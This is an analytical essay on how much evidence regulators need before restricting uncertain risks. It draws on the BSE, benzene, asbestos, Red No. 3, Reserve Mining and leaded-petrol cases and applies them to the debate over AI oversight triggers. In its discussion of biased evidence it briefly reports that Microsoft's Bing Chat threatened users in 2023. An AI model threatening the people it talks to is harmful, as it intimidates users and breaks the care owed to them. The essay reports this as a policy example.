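# Regulating before the risk can be measured: evidence thresholds in environmental, drug and merger law, and triggers for AI oversight

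## The problem of deciding before a risk can be measured

The law usually requires regulators of chemicals, medicines, mergers and new technologies to have evidence before they impose restrictions to prevent harm. The amount and kind of evidence required is called the evidentiary threshold. Setting this threshold is fairly easy when past accidents show how often a harm occurs, but much harder when the product is new or the harm takes years to appear. An authority may then act on a danger that isn't real (a false alarm) or fail to act on one that is (a missed harm). Governments have faced this problem for decades with food, drugs and pollutants, and now face it with the most capable AI models.

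Britain faced this problem in November 1986, when officials acknowledged the first cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. They soon traced its spread to feed that contained the rendered remains of other animals, but they did not know whether people could catch it from beef. According to *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a history by van Zwanenberg and Millstone published by the European Environment Agency, nobody knew which tissues carried the infection, how much they carried, or whether some dose was too small to matter. No test could reliably detect the infection before an animal fell ill. The Ministry of Agriculture suspected that BSE came from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep with no record of harming people. But experiments indicated that nobody could predict which animals a strain of scrapie would infect once it had jumped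 species.

The possible responses differed in cost by a factor of about ten thousand. Most of the visibly sick cattle were going into human food, and compensating farmers for removing them would have cost about £1.5 million up to mid-1988. Eradicating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the whole national herd, at a cost of £12–15 billion. In early 1988 officials recommended the cheaper measure. The minister, John MacGregor, rejected it, asking where the offsetting savings would come from and arguing that it would worsen the export position. An expert working party under Sir Richard Southwood reversed that decision in the summer. According to the government's summary in Hansard, the record of Parliament, the working party judged the risk to humans "remote" in its 1989 report and added that the implications would be serious if that assessment proved wrong.

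The experts could say little more than that, so ministers had no probability to work from. Whether ministers behaved well is still disputed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the ministry put beef sales ahead of public health, while the official Phillips inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had been anxious to protect health but did not always act in time.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

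In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that can be measured. A car insurer faces risk in this sense because it can use records of millions of past journeys to estimate how often drivers crash. Under Knightian uncertainty, the chances can't be measured, even if the possible outcomes are clear. Under deep uncertainty, there is no agreed estimate of the probabilities, and sometimes no agreement on the possible outcomes either. BSE in 1988 was a case of deep uncertainty. The possible outcomes ranged from no human cases to a large epidemic, and because of the incubation period, nobody would know for years which would occur.

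Some decision theorists reject the distinction, arguing that a probability is always available because anyone forced to bet on BSE would have revealed one. This holds for a private gambler, but a public authority has to justify its probability to people who hold a different one, and often to a court. One well-informed adviser could have put the chance of human infection at one in twenty and another at one in ten thousand, and neither could have shown the other to be wrong.

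### The question, the standard and the burden

A regulator that can't estimate the probability of harm still has to meet the law's requirements, and arguments about how much evidence the law requires tend to confuse three things. The substantive question is what somebody has to prove: that a product has harmed people, that it probably will, or only that it might. The standard of proof is how firmly they have to prove it, such as "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

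With BSE, requiring evidence of probable rather than possible harm could by itself have delayed permissible action by about eight years. In May 1988, participants in a meeting that included senior government advisers recorded that the disease might pass to humans. Ministers could have acted then under a law that required only possible harm. Evidence of probable harm came on 20 March 1996, when the government's advisory committee reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. The committee had no direct evidence of a link but named exposure to BSE as the most likely explanation. Studies in 1996 and 1997 then provided direct evidence.

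People who complain about a low standard of proof often object to how little has to be proved. A regulator could, for example, prove beyond reasonable doubt that a harm is possible without showing that it is likely.

On 22 March 1996 the European Union's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove transmission to humans. Five days later the European Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef, on the ground that "a risk of transmission cannot be excluded". The Prime Minister, John Major, told Parliament that science did not justify the ban and that it was "totally disproportionate" (Hansard, 1996), and Britain sued. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that institutions facing an uncertain risk to health may take protective measures before the reality and seriousness of that risk "become fully apparent".

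The European Court of Justice would annul the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". This is a standard of review, which governs how far judges defer to an authority, not a standard of proof. About seven months earlier, the court's adviser had written in the *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro in Cases C-157/96 and C-180/96* (1997) that without irrefutable scientific evidence, the court had no basis for judging whether the measure was adequate. Inconclusive evidence therefore counted against Britain, which was challenging the ban. If the Commission had been required to show that nothing milder would do, the same evidence might well have led the court to annul the ban.

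### When acting is worth its cost

Suppose for a moment that the regulator does have a probability, *p*, that the harm is real. Acting costs *C* either way. Not acting costs *L* if the harm is real and nothing if it is not, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a restriction costs $2 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion, the regulator should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 2%. A legal standard of "more likely than not" sets the threshold at 50%. A regulator bound by that standard would not act at a 40% chance of harm, accepting an expected loss of $40 billion to save $2 billion. The two thresholds differ so much because a false alarm wastes $2 billion, while a missed harm costs $98 billion more than acting would have. For a $2 billion restriction, a 50% threshold is right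 only when the loss at stake is $4 billion.

The rule assumes that acting averts the whole loss. If acting averts only a fraction *e*, the threshold probability rises to *C*/(*eL*), so a restriction that halves the loss is justified only if the probability of harm is above 4%. The rule also gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar, and it leaves out the value of waiting when better evidence is expected.

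A larger problem than these arises when the inputs are missing, as they were with BSE. In 1998 Britain's agriculture departments expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001. If removing the visibly sick cattle early on, for £1.5 million, could have averted even 1% of that bill, the measure was worth taking at any probability above roughly 3.6%. A probability described only as "remote" could be above or below that figure.

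The size of the loss was just as hard to estimate. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite a 1999 estimate that there might be no more than another hundred cases of variant CJD, or eventually up to a million. If each death is valued at £2 million, purely for illustration, a hundred deaths come to £200 million, which would not justify slaughtering the herd at a cost of £12 billion even if the deaths were certain. But a million deaths come to £2 trillion, and a 0.6% probability of that loss would be enough to justify the slaughter.

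More than a decade later, the range was still wide. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic in the UK*, predicted a peak of around 11 cases a year, with a 95% interval of 1 to 65. By 2024 the British total was 178, according to *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, and the last known British patient had died in 2016. The total partly reflects Britain's controls on feed and offal, and nobody can say what it would have been without them, so it does not prove that those who thought mass slaughter excessive were right.

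### Rules that need no probability

Decision theorists have proposed ways to choose without *p*. Under maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the regulator works out how far each option could fall short of whatever would have been best in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The two rules can disagree, as they do for this expensive restriction (payoffs and regrets in billions of dollars):

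| | Harm not real | Harm real | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | −60 | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | −100 | −100 | 40 |

Maximin favours acting, because the worst possible loss is 60 from acting and 100 from waiting. Minimax regret favours waiting, because the most a regulator could regret is the 40 that acting would have saved, compared with 60 wasted on an unnecessary restriction. If the restriction cost $2 billion, both rules would favour acting.

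Neither rule fully avoids assumptions about probability. In a two-by-two table like this one, maximin favours acting whenever *C* is below *L*, which amounts to treating the harm as certain. Minimax regret favours acting whenever *C* is below half of *L*, which amounts to giving the harm a 50% chance. Both rules still need a figure for *L*, and someone has to decide which possible harms to include. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to dominate a maximin table, including one that the restriction itself might cause. To exclude fanciful harms, a regulator has to require some evidence before adding a harm to the table, which brings back the original problem of deciding how much evidence to require.

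### Control is easiest when knowledge is poorest

While regulators wait for better measurements of a risk, the technology becomes harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

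BSE may have been cheapest to limit in 1979, seven years before the first acknowledged case. That year the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended minimum processing standards for the plants that turned slaughterhouse waste into feed. A new government withdrew the proposed regulations as unnecessary, though it is unclear how much the standards would have achieved. By the end of 1986, people had already eaten many infected cattle.

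Some of the entrenchment was political. Once ministers had declared British beef perfectly safe, any further precaution could undermine that claim. In 1990 civil servants successfully opposed a rule requiring slaughterhouses to remove the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, because the change would provoke debate and lead to demands for more expensive controls. Waiting also did not produce evidence by itself. An experiment to see whether cattle fed on scrapie-infected rations would develop BSE, an obvious test of the ministry's theory, did not start until 1996.

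The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on evidence published before December 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. The capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "implementing ineffective or even harmful interventions", and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

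They trace the problem to two causes. First, scientific understanding is limited, so developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards. Second, companies hold much of the evidence, disclose little about their training data, and have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Competition also rewards quick release, and major legislation takes years while the best systems improve from month to month.

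Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that a poor early rule can become entrenched too. For example, some current rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Developers have since found ways to raise capability by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count.

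In 2025 several AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Like the Commission when it banned beef in 1996, they acted on possible harm, but they were judging evidence about products they wanted to sell.

Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy. Lawmakers, regulators and AI developers have between them tried five answers to the question of how much evidence should be enough:

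- Some laws make the authority wait until it has shown that a significant risk exists.
- Precautionary statutes let it act earlier, on a reasonable expectation of harm.
- Drug regulators act in steps, responding more strongly as reports of a suspected side effect build up.
- Merger law can presume harm once the authority has proved some simpler fact, and then leaves the companies to rebut the presumption, even in young markets where shares and rivals are still unsettled.
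- AI developers' safety frameworks fix the trigger in advance, with a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, stated safeguards will be in place.

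## Waiting until a significant risk is shown

Laws that make an authority wait until it has shown a significant risk protect people from the authority's mistakes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave perhaps the fullest defence of waiting in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that the same thing usually brings both safety and danger. A vaccine that protects millions may injure a few, and a regulator who bans it because of the injuries also takes away the protection. Compliance also costs money, some of which people would have spent on things that keep them alive. Regulation therefore harms people too, though usually nobody can identify them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later made a similar argument against the precautionary principle.

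Wildavsky also thought that people mostly find out what is dangerous by using things, on a small scale at first, and correcting what goes wrong. He called the alternative "trial without error", where nobody may try anything until they have proved it harmless, which they can't do without trying it. He accepted that governments should prevent the dangers they can predict well. For other dangers he preferred resilience, the capacity to absorb a harm and recover from it. A society that spends heavily on guarding against guessed dangers will often guard against the wrong ones and have less left to deal with those that do occur.

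The other worry is that an official who is allowed to act on any possible harm could act against almost anyone, because almost anything might cause harm. This worry shaped the best-known American ruling on how much evidence a safety regulator needs.

### The Benzene decision

Manufacturers use benzene, a liquid that evaporates easily, to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. By 1976 the US government's occupational health researchers considered it proved that benzene causes leukaemia, though the evidence came from workers who had breathed a lot of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets exposure limits for American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, up to $205 million on first-year running costs, and $34 million a year after that. About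 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. The initial cost per worker was $1,390 in rubber factories and $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene, where only 300 workers stood to gain.

OSHA had very little evidence about the effects of exposure at 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, and those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. But they had probably also worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. OSHA instead presumed that a carcinogen has no safe level unless somebody proves one, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. Under that policy it didn't matter whether 10 ppm was dangerous, and OSHA didn't ask about this when it invited comments on the new limit.

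The Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) read the statute as requiring OSHA to find a "significant risk" before it set any permanent standard. He wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Scientists had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected carcinogens, and OSHA's presumption would have let it impose enormous costs to regulate any of them, with perhaps no discernible benefit. Stevens thought that such an open-ended grant of authority might be unconstitutional.

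Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. This 50% threshold applies to the claim that the risk is significant, and a significant risk can be a small one. A 50% threshold for the harm itself would be far too high when the possible loss is very large. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act. So a regulator who is 51% sure that the chance of death is one in a thousand, and otherwise believes it is zero, could act on an overall probability of about 1 in 2,000.

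Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and denied that it would force OSHA to wait for deaths before acting. OSHA could interpret the data using conservative assumptions, "risking error on the side of overprotection", provided that a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also order monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, and use the results to check whether the limit was right.

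That makes the Benzene test, at least as written, much less demanding than its reputation suggests. But only three of the nine justices signed this part of the opinion, and Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the Court had made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The case of cottonseed mills gives his objection some support. According to a Justice Department brief, all the medical experts agreed that the dust in those mills had biological effects similar to those of the dust in cotton textile mills. They unanimously recommended medical surveillance, partly to gather the evidence needed to estimate the risk accurately. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor applied the Benzene test and found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits.

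### What the benzene delay cost

OSHA brought back the 1 ppm limit in September 1987, as its *Benzene* (1987) records. By then researchers had much of the evidence missing in 1978. For example, *Benzene and leukemia*, published in April 1987, estimated each worker's cumulative exposure from old air samples and found leukaemia deaths at 3.4 times the expected rate (95% interval 1.5 to 6.4). According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA now predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm. That is ten times the risk in Stevens's petrol example. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm only because it judged a lower limit infeasible.

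Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated how many deaths would result from the delay. They combined the number of exposed workers in seven occupational groups with dose-response data from three epidemiological studies, and assumed that halving a worker's exposure would halve the risk. They concluded that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths, not counting deaths from other blood diseases. An industry witness in the original proceedings had estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years, or about three between 1978 and 1987.

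The proportionality assumption matters a lot. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk* (1989), published in the same journal volume, disputed the exposure records from the plant that supplied most of the data. Workers there probably breathed much more benzene than the published figures indicated, and the risk seemed to rise steeply at high doses, perhaps starting at a threshold. If so, low exposures are less dangerous than Nicholson and Landrigan assumed, and the delay killed fewer people.

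By OSHA's cost figures, complying with the limit from 1978 to 1987 would have cost very roughly $750 million. That is about $1.5 million per death avoided if the limit would have prevented 490 deaths, $25 million if it would have prevented 30, and $250 million using the industry's estimate of deaths avoided. Most people would accept the lowest of these costs but not the highest. So even with ten more years of data, the experts could not agree whether the limit would have been worth its cost in those years, though the case for it had clearly become stronger.

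The Court caused only part of the delay. OSHA could have tried again in 1980, using the conservative assumptions Stevens had allowed, but it did not propose a new limit until December 1985. A demanding evidentiary threshold gives a reluctant agency a respectable reason not to act, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the delay came from the threshold and how much from the reluctance.

### Asbestos, and the evidence nobody had to produce

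The U.S. Supreme Court (1981) held in a case about cotton dust that once OSHA had found a significant risk, it did not have to show that a rule's benefits outweighed its costs. Benzene had left that question open. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a harder task under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. To restrict a chemical already on the market, it had to show an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing harm against cost, and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

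The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because scientists had broadly agreed since the 1960s that it causes cancer. After ten years of work and more than a hundred studies, the agency banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. It expected the ban to cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future deaths were discounted, which is roughly $2–5 million a life.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's asbestos ban. Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was toxic but found fault with nearly everything the EPA had done next. The agency had compared a total ban with no further regulation, and had not worked out how many lives the options in between, such as labels or stricter workplace controls, would save. Smith held that it had to estimate the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the least burdensome. He also noted that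 banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43–76 million each, and that banning asbestos shingles would cost $72–106 million per life saved. The EPA argued that the ban would also save lives after 2000, which it had not counted. Smith answered that an agency can't stop counting after thirteen years and then use the uncounted lives as a "trump card".

Smith's objection about substitutes is a specific case of Wildavsky's argument. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the EPA hoped to prevent, and Smith thought the agency's case was strongest there. But engineers the EPA had commissioned warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. The agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result, or assessed the cancer risk from plastic pipe, whose manufacture involves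 another known carcinogen. Smith wrote that a death counts the same whether asbestos or a substitute causes it.

That criticism seems right, and a regulator can address it. The demand for a separate estimate of every milder option is more troubling, because it multiplies the evidence needed for a ban even when nobody disputes the hazard. Many in the EPA and in environmental groups concluded that no ban could survive such a test. Rothschild (2023) disagrees in *Unreasonable Risk*, which draws on the agency's archives. She found that the EPA had the information to quantify and put a money value on many of the health benefits but refused to, and that the ban would have passed a cost-benefit test if it had done so. Either way, the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the Act before Congress amended it in 2016.

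The EPA never reached a cost-benefit test for most chemicals because it had no data on them. Companies did not have to test the tens of thousands of chemicals already on sale in 1976 unless the EPA ordered them to. In most cases, it first had to make a formal finding that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to it in substantial quantities. According to *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the EPA therefore had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could ask for the information needed to identify them. The EPA took three to five years to finish a rule ordering tests, and companies then took another two years or more to do the tests. In the 37 years to 2013, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or classes of chemical.

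This trap is a bigger flaw than the high evidentiary threshold. Voluntary testing could only give the EPA grounds to regulate a company's product, while a company that did no tests avoided regulation. Under such a law, a lack of evidence of harm is very weak evidence that a product is safe.

In 2016 Congress let the EPA order tests without first finding a risk, required it to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule, and dropped the "least burdensome" requirement. The agency must now ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and can consider it only when choosing how to respond. Rothschild recounts that Democrats accepted wider limits on states' power to pass stricter rules in exchange. She thinks this was a bad bargain, since the EPA still struggles to quantify health harms.

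Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals that the EPA chose for evaluation in December 2016, but the work was slow. The agency published a draft in March 2020, and it split the evaluation in two after a court ruled that it should not have excluded older uses (EPA, 2021). In March 2024 it issued a new ban on chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. Industry groups challenged the ban in the appeals court that had overturned most of the EPA's 1989 asbestos ban.

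### The case for waiting on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-developed argument for applying a similar standard to AI. In a 2024 essay they considered three ways of estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are none. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as physicists sometimes can, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is expert judgement. Forecasters can show that their judgement is good by making many predictions and checking them, but they can't do this for an event that happens once or never. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are too unreliable for policy, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people reject.

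Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to aim for resilience, which they mean in much the same sense as Wildavsky and discuss at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Most attacks that AI might assist have later steps that defenders can block. For example, governments can strengthen computer security, which helps whether or not AI makes attackers more capable. They warn that confining powerful models to a few approved companies would make society less resilient, because fewer people could study the models or use them for defence, and a failure at one company would do more damage.

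Their objection to the probabilities is stronger against expensive measures than against cheap ones. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38%. A measure that costs 0.1% of the loss it would avert is worth taking on either estimate. If it costs 1%, it is worth taking only on the specialists' estimate, and nobody can say which estimate is right. Both groups may be guessing, but the true figure could be above 3% as well as far below 0.1%, so the unreliability of the estimates is not evidence that the risk is small.

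The difficulty is worse for a regulator that bears the burden of proof. OSHA eventually met the Benzene test because some workers had breathed more benzene than others, and epidemiologists could compare the deaths in each group. Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, so an AI regulator required to provide that kind of proof would lose every time, however dangerous the model.

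Trial and error also has limits. It works well when mistakes are small and show up quickly, as when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. Leukaemia and the human form of BSE can take years to appear after exposure, so people went on being exposed long after the error had begun. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first error could be very large. Resilience would still help, but probably not enough to make trial and error acceptable in that case.

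### Asking for evidence first

Other researchers would set the evidentiary threshold according to how far a policy commits the government. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. He said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science.

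Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies disclose what suits them. When users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about models' openly prejudiced statements than about subtler bias in how models describe people. A record of safe operation can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.

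Casper and colleagues also compare recent debates about AI with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. They invite readers to guess which of the two certain quotations come from. The likeness is real but proves less than they suggest, because anyone who thinks the evidence for a danger is weak will say so in similar words, whether or not they are right. The tobacco industry was wrong because strong evidence against smoking already existed by the mid-1960s, and the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much weaker. Casper and colleagues fairly complain that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, but this affects how far to trust those authors and does not refute their argument.

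The Toxic Substances Control Act is a better precedent for their case, though they don't use it. They quote legal advice that warns companies not to write down hazards they notice, because a court might later see the documents. A developer that expects evidence of risk to lead to regulation has the same reason not to look for that evidence.

Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules they argue the reverse, that ignorance is a reason to act now. They list 15 goals, among them:

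- registration of the most advanced models with the government
- risk assessments by the developer and by independent experts
- monitoring after release, and prompt reports of serious incidents
- protection for employees who report violations

They accept training compute as a trigger for rules of this kind. Compute is a poor proxy for danger, but when the trigger applies to a model that isn't dangerous, the developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

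This seems to be the strongest part of their paper, but I have two reservations. First, an independent assessment of a frontier model costs far more than filling in a form, and the paper treats the burden as negligible too readily. Second, tests and incident reports can show what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail, but not how often an unprecedented event will occur, so somebody will still have to judge how likely a dangerous capability is to lead to a disaster.

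The two sides now nearly agree about gathering evidence. In July 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a revised version of their argument, this time with a statement of their commercial interests. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had exploited uncertainty, and asked governments to help produce evidence faster. They wanted incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure by developers (which several governments now require in some form), monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. They still considered marginal risk important, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

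An AI law could combine most of this with Stevens's 1980 opinion. The regulator could order tests without first proving a risk. To restrict a model, it would need to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though it could rely on cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. Such a law would protect developers from restrictions based on vague fears, and the regulator would not be left without data as the EPA was. But if the tests were inconclusive, the regulator would not have met its burden of proof, and the developer could release the model.

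## Acting on a reasonable expectation of harm, as precautionary statutes allow

Under the Benzene test, inconclusive evidence leaves a product on sale. Legislators have also written laws that let an authority restrict a product on inconclusive evidence, and how much evidence is enough depends largely on a few words in each law. People usually group these laws under the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify withholding protective action. But the laws differ so much that one can learn little about any of them from that label.

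### A trigger that ignores human risk

The strictest of these statutes is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958. It bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating a food additive as safe once tests have shown that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress applied the same rule to colour additives in 1960, as the FDA notes. A sound test showing that an additive causes cancer in one species is enough, so the agency doesn't have to estimate how many people will fall ill.

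In January 2025 the FDA used the clause to ban Red No. 3, a dye in food and medicines. It concluded that the dye met its ordinary safety standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", but that the law required a ban anyway (Federal Register, 2025). Two feeding studies published in 1987 had found thyroid tumours in male rats whose diet was up to 4% dye. The tumours seem to result from a hormonal change to which rodents are much more sensitive than people, and researchers found no cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA estimated the heaviest human consumption at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and rats showed no harmful thyroid effects at 35.8. It put this margin at 210-fold, although the two figures give about 143.

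In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two cosmetic dyes after estimating that the lifetime risk of cancer was at most one in 9 million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in 1987 that the Delaney Clause was "extraordinarily rigid" and made no exception for trivial risks. The second dye's estimated risk was far smaller than the one-in-a-billion risk that Justice Stevens called clearly insignificant in the Benzene case.

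A rule this simple avoids the long argument about low doses that delayed the benzene limit, but it doesn't guarantee speed. The FDA had concluded by 1990 that Red No. 3 causes cancer in rats, and it ended the dye's use in cosmetics that year, but it left the dye in food until campaigners petitioned for a ban more than thirty years later. Congress has also made exceptions when the results were too awkward. It stopped the FDA from banning the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and it took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996.

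The larger problem is that tumours in rats are a poor guide to danger to people. The clause can force the FDA to ban a dye it considers harmless, while an additive that damages the nerves or the heart doesn't trigger it.

### Weak evidence and a slower remedy

Most precautionary statutes require some judgement about danger to people. In 1972 the American government sued the Reserve Mining Company under a water law that covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The company processed iron ore in Minnesota and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, which had reached Duluth's drinking water. Workers who breathed asbestos had high rates of cancer, including stomach and bowel cancers that some researchers blamed on swallowed fibres. But nobody had shown that drinking the fibres harmed anyone.

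In April 1974 the trial judge ordered the plant to close at once, but the Eighth Circuit suspended the order within days. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court accepted that harm was not more likely than not. But it held that "endangering" covers potential as well as actual harm, and that an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough to make the discharge unlawful.

The judges still refused to close the plant, which produced 12% of the nation's iron ore according to Resources' *compromise on taconite*. They required Reserve to clean up its air emissions promptly, because the evidence about inhaled fibres was stronger, but gave it a reasonable time to move its dumping from the water to land.

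The Eighth Circuit therefore treated weak evidence as enough to act on, but chose a slower and cheaper remedy because the evidence was weak. Such a remedy does less damage if the alarm is false, as the alarm about Duluth's water may well have been. Studies begun in 1973 did not confirm any serious threat to people who drank it, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. But a slower remedy allows more harm if the danger is real. The Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company* records that appeals continued until 1980, the year the dumping in the lake stopped. If the medical theory had been right, people would have gone on drinking the fibres until the city could filter them out.

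### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "endanger"

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more efficiently. Fifty years later about 90% of the country's petrol contained it, and vehicles produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. But people also took it in from food and water, and small children from flakes of old paint, so it was hard to say how much harm came from exhaust.

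In 1970 Congress gave the EPA power to control or prohibit fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973, after a court gave it 30 days to decide, the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol in five steps, from 1.7 grams a gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979. It said lead emissions presented "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children.

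The Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm and that lead from petrol alone caused it. A three-judge panel struck down the rules by two to one. All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rules by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, explained why nobody could supply the proof that the manufacturers demanded:

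- Cars had emitted lead at such high levels for only 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet breathed that much for a lifetime.
- Everybody breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.
- Lead from exhaust mixed in the body with lead from food and paint.
- Researchers could not decently poison volunteers to speed up the results.

Wright argued that "endanger" means something less than actual harm, since a town in the path of a hurricane is endangered even if the storm misses it. He read another section of the same Act, which applied only to pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, as requiring actual harm. Congress had used different words for fuel additives, and Wright assumed that the difference was deliberate.

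Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected any fixed probability threshold. Danger, he wrote, combines the chance of harm with its severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger people as much as a greater risk of a lesser one. He limited this principle in a footnote, noting that the D.C. Circuit had recently let regulators give minimal attention to the worst kind of nuclear accident because it was so improbable, and that even a certain harm might be too trivial to justify regulation.

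This sliding scale resembles the expected-cost rule, *p* × *L* > *C*, but mostly leaves out *C*, the cost of the restriction. A cheap restriction needs about as much evidence as a ruinously expensive one if both address the same danger. Cost mattered more at the next stage, when the EPA chose a gradual reduction over a ban, much as the judges in Minnesota had chosen a slow clean-up over closure.

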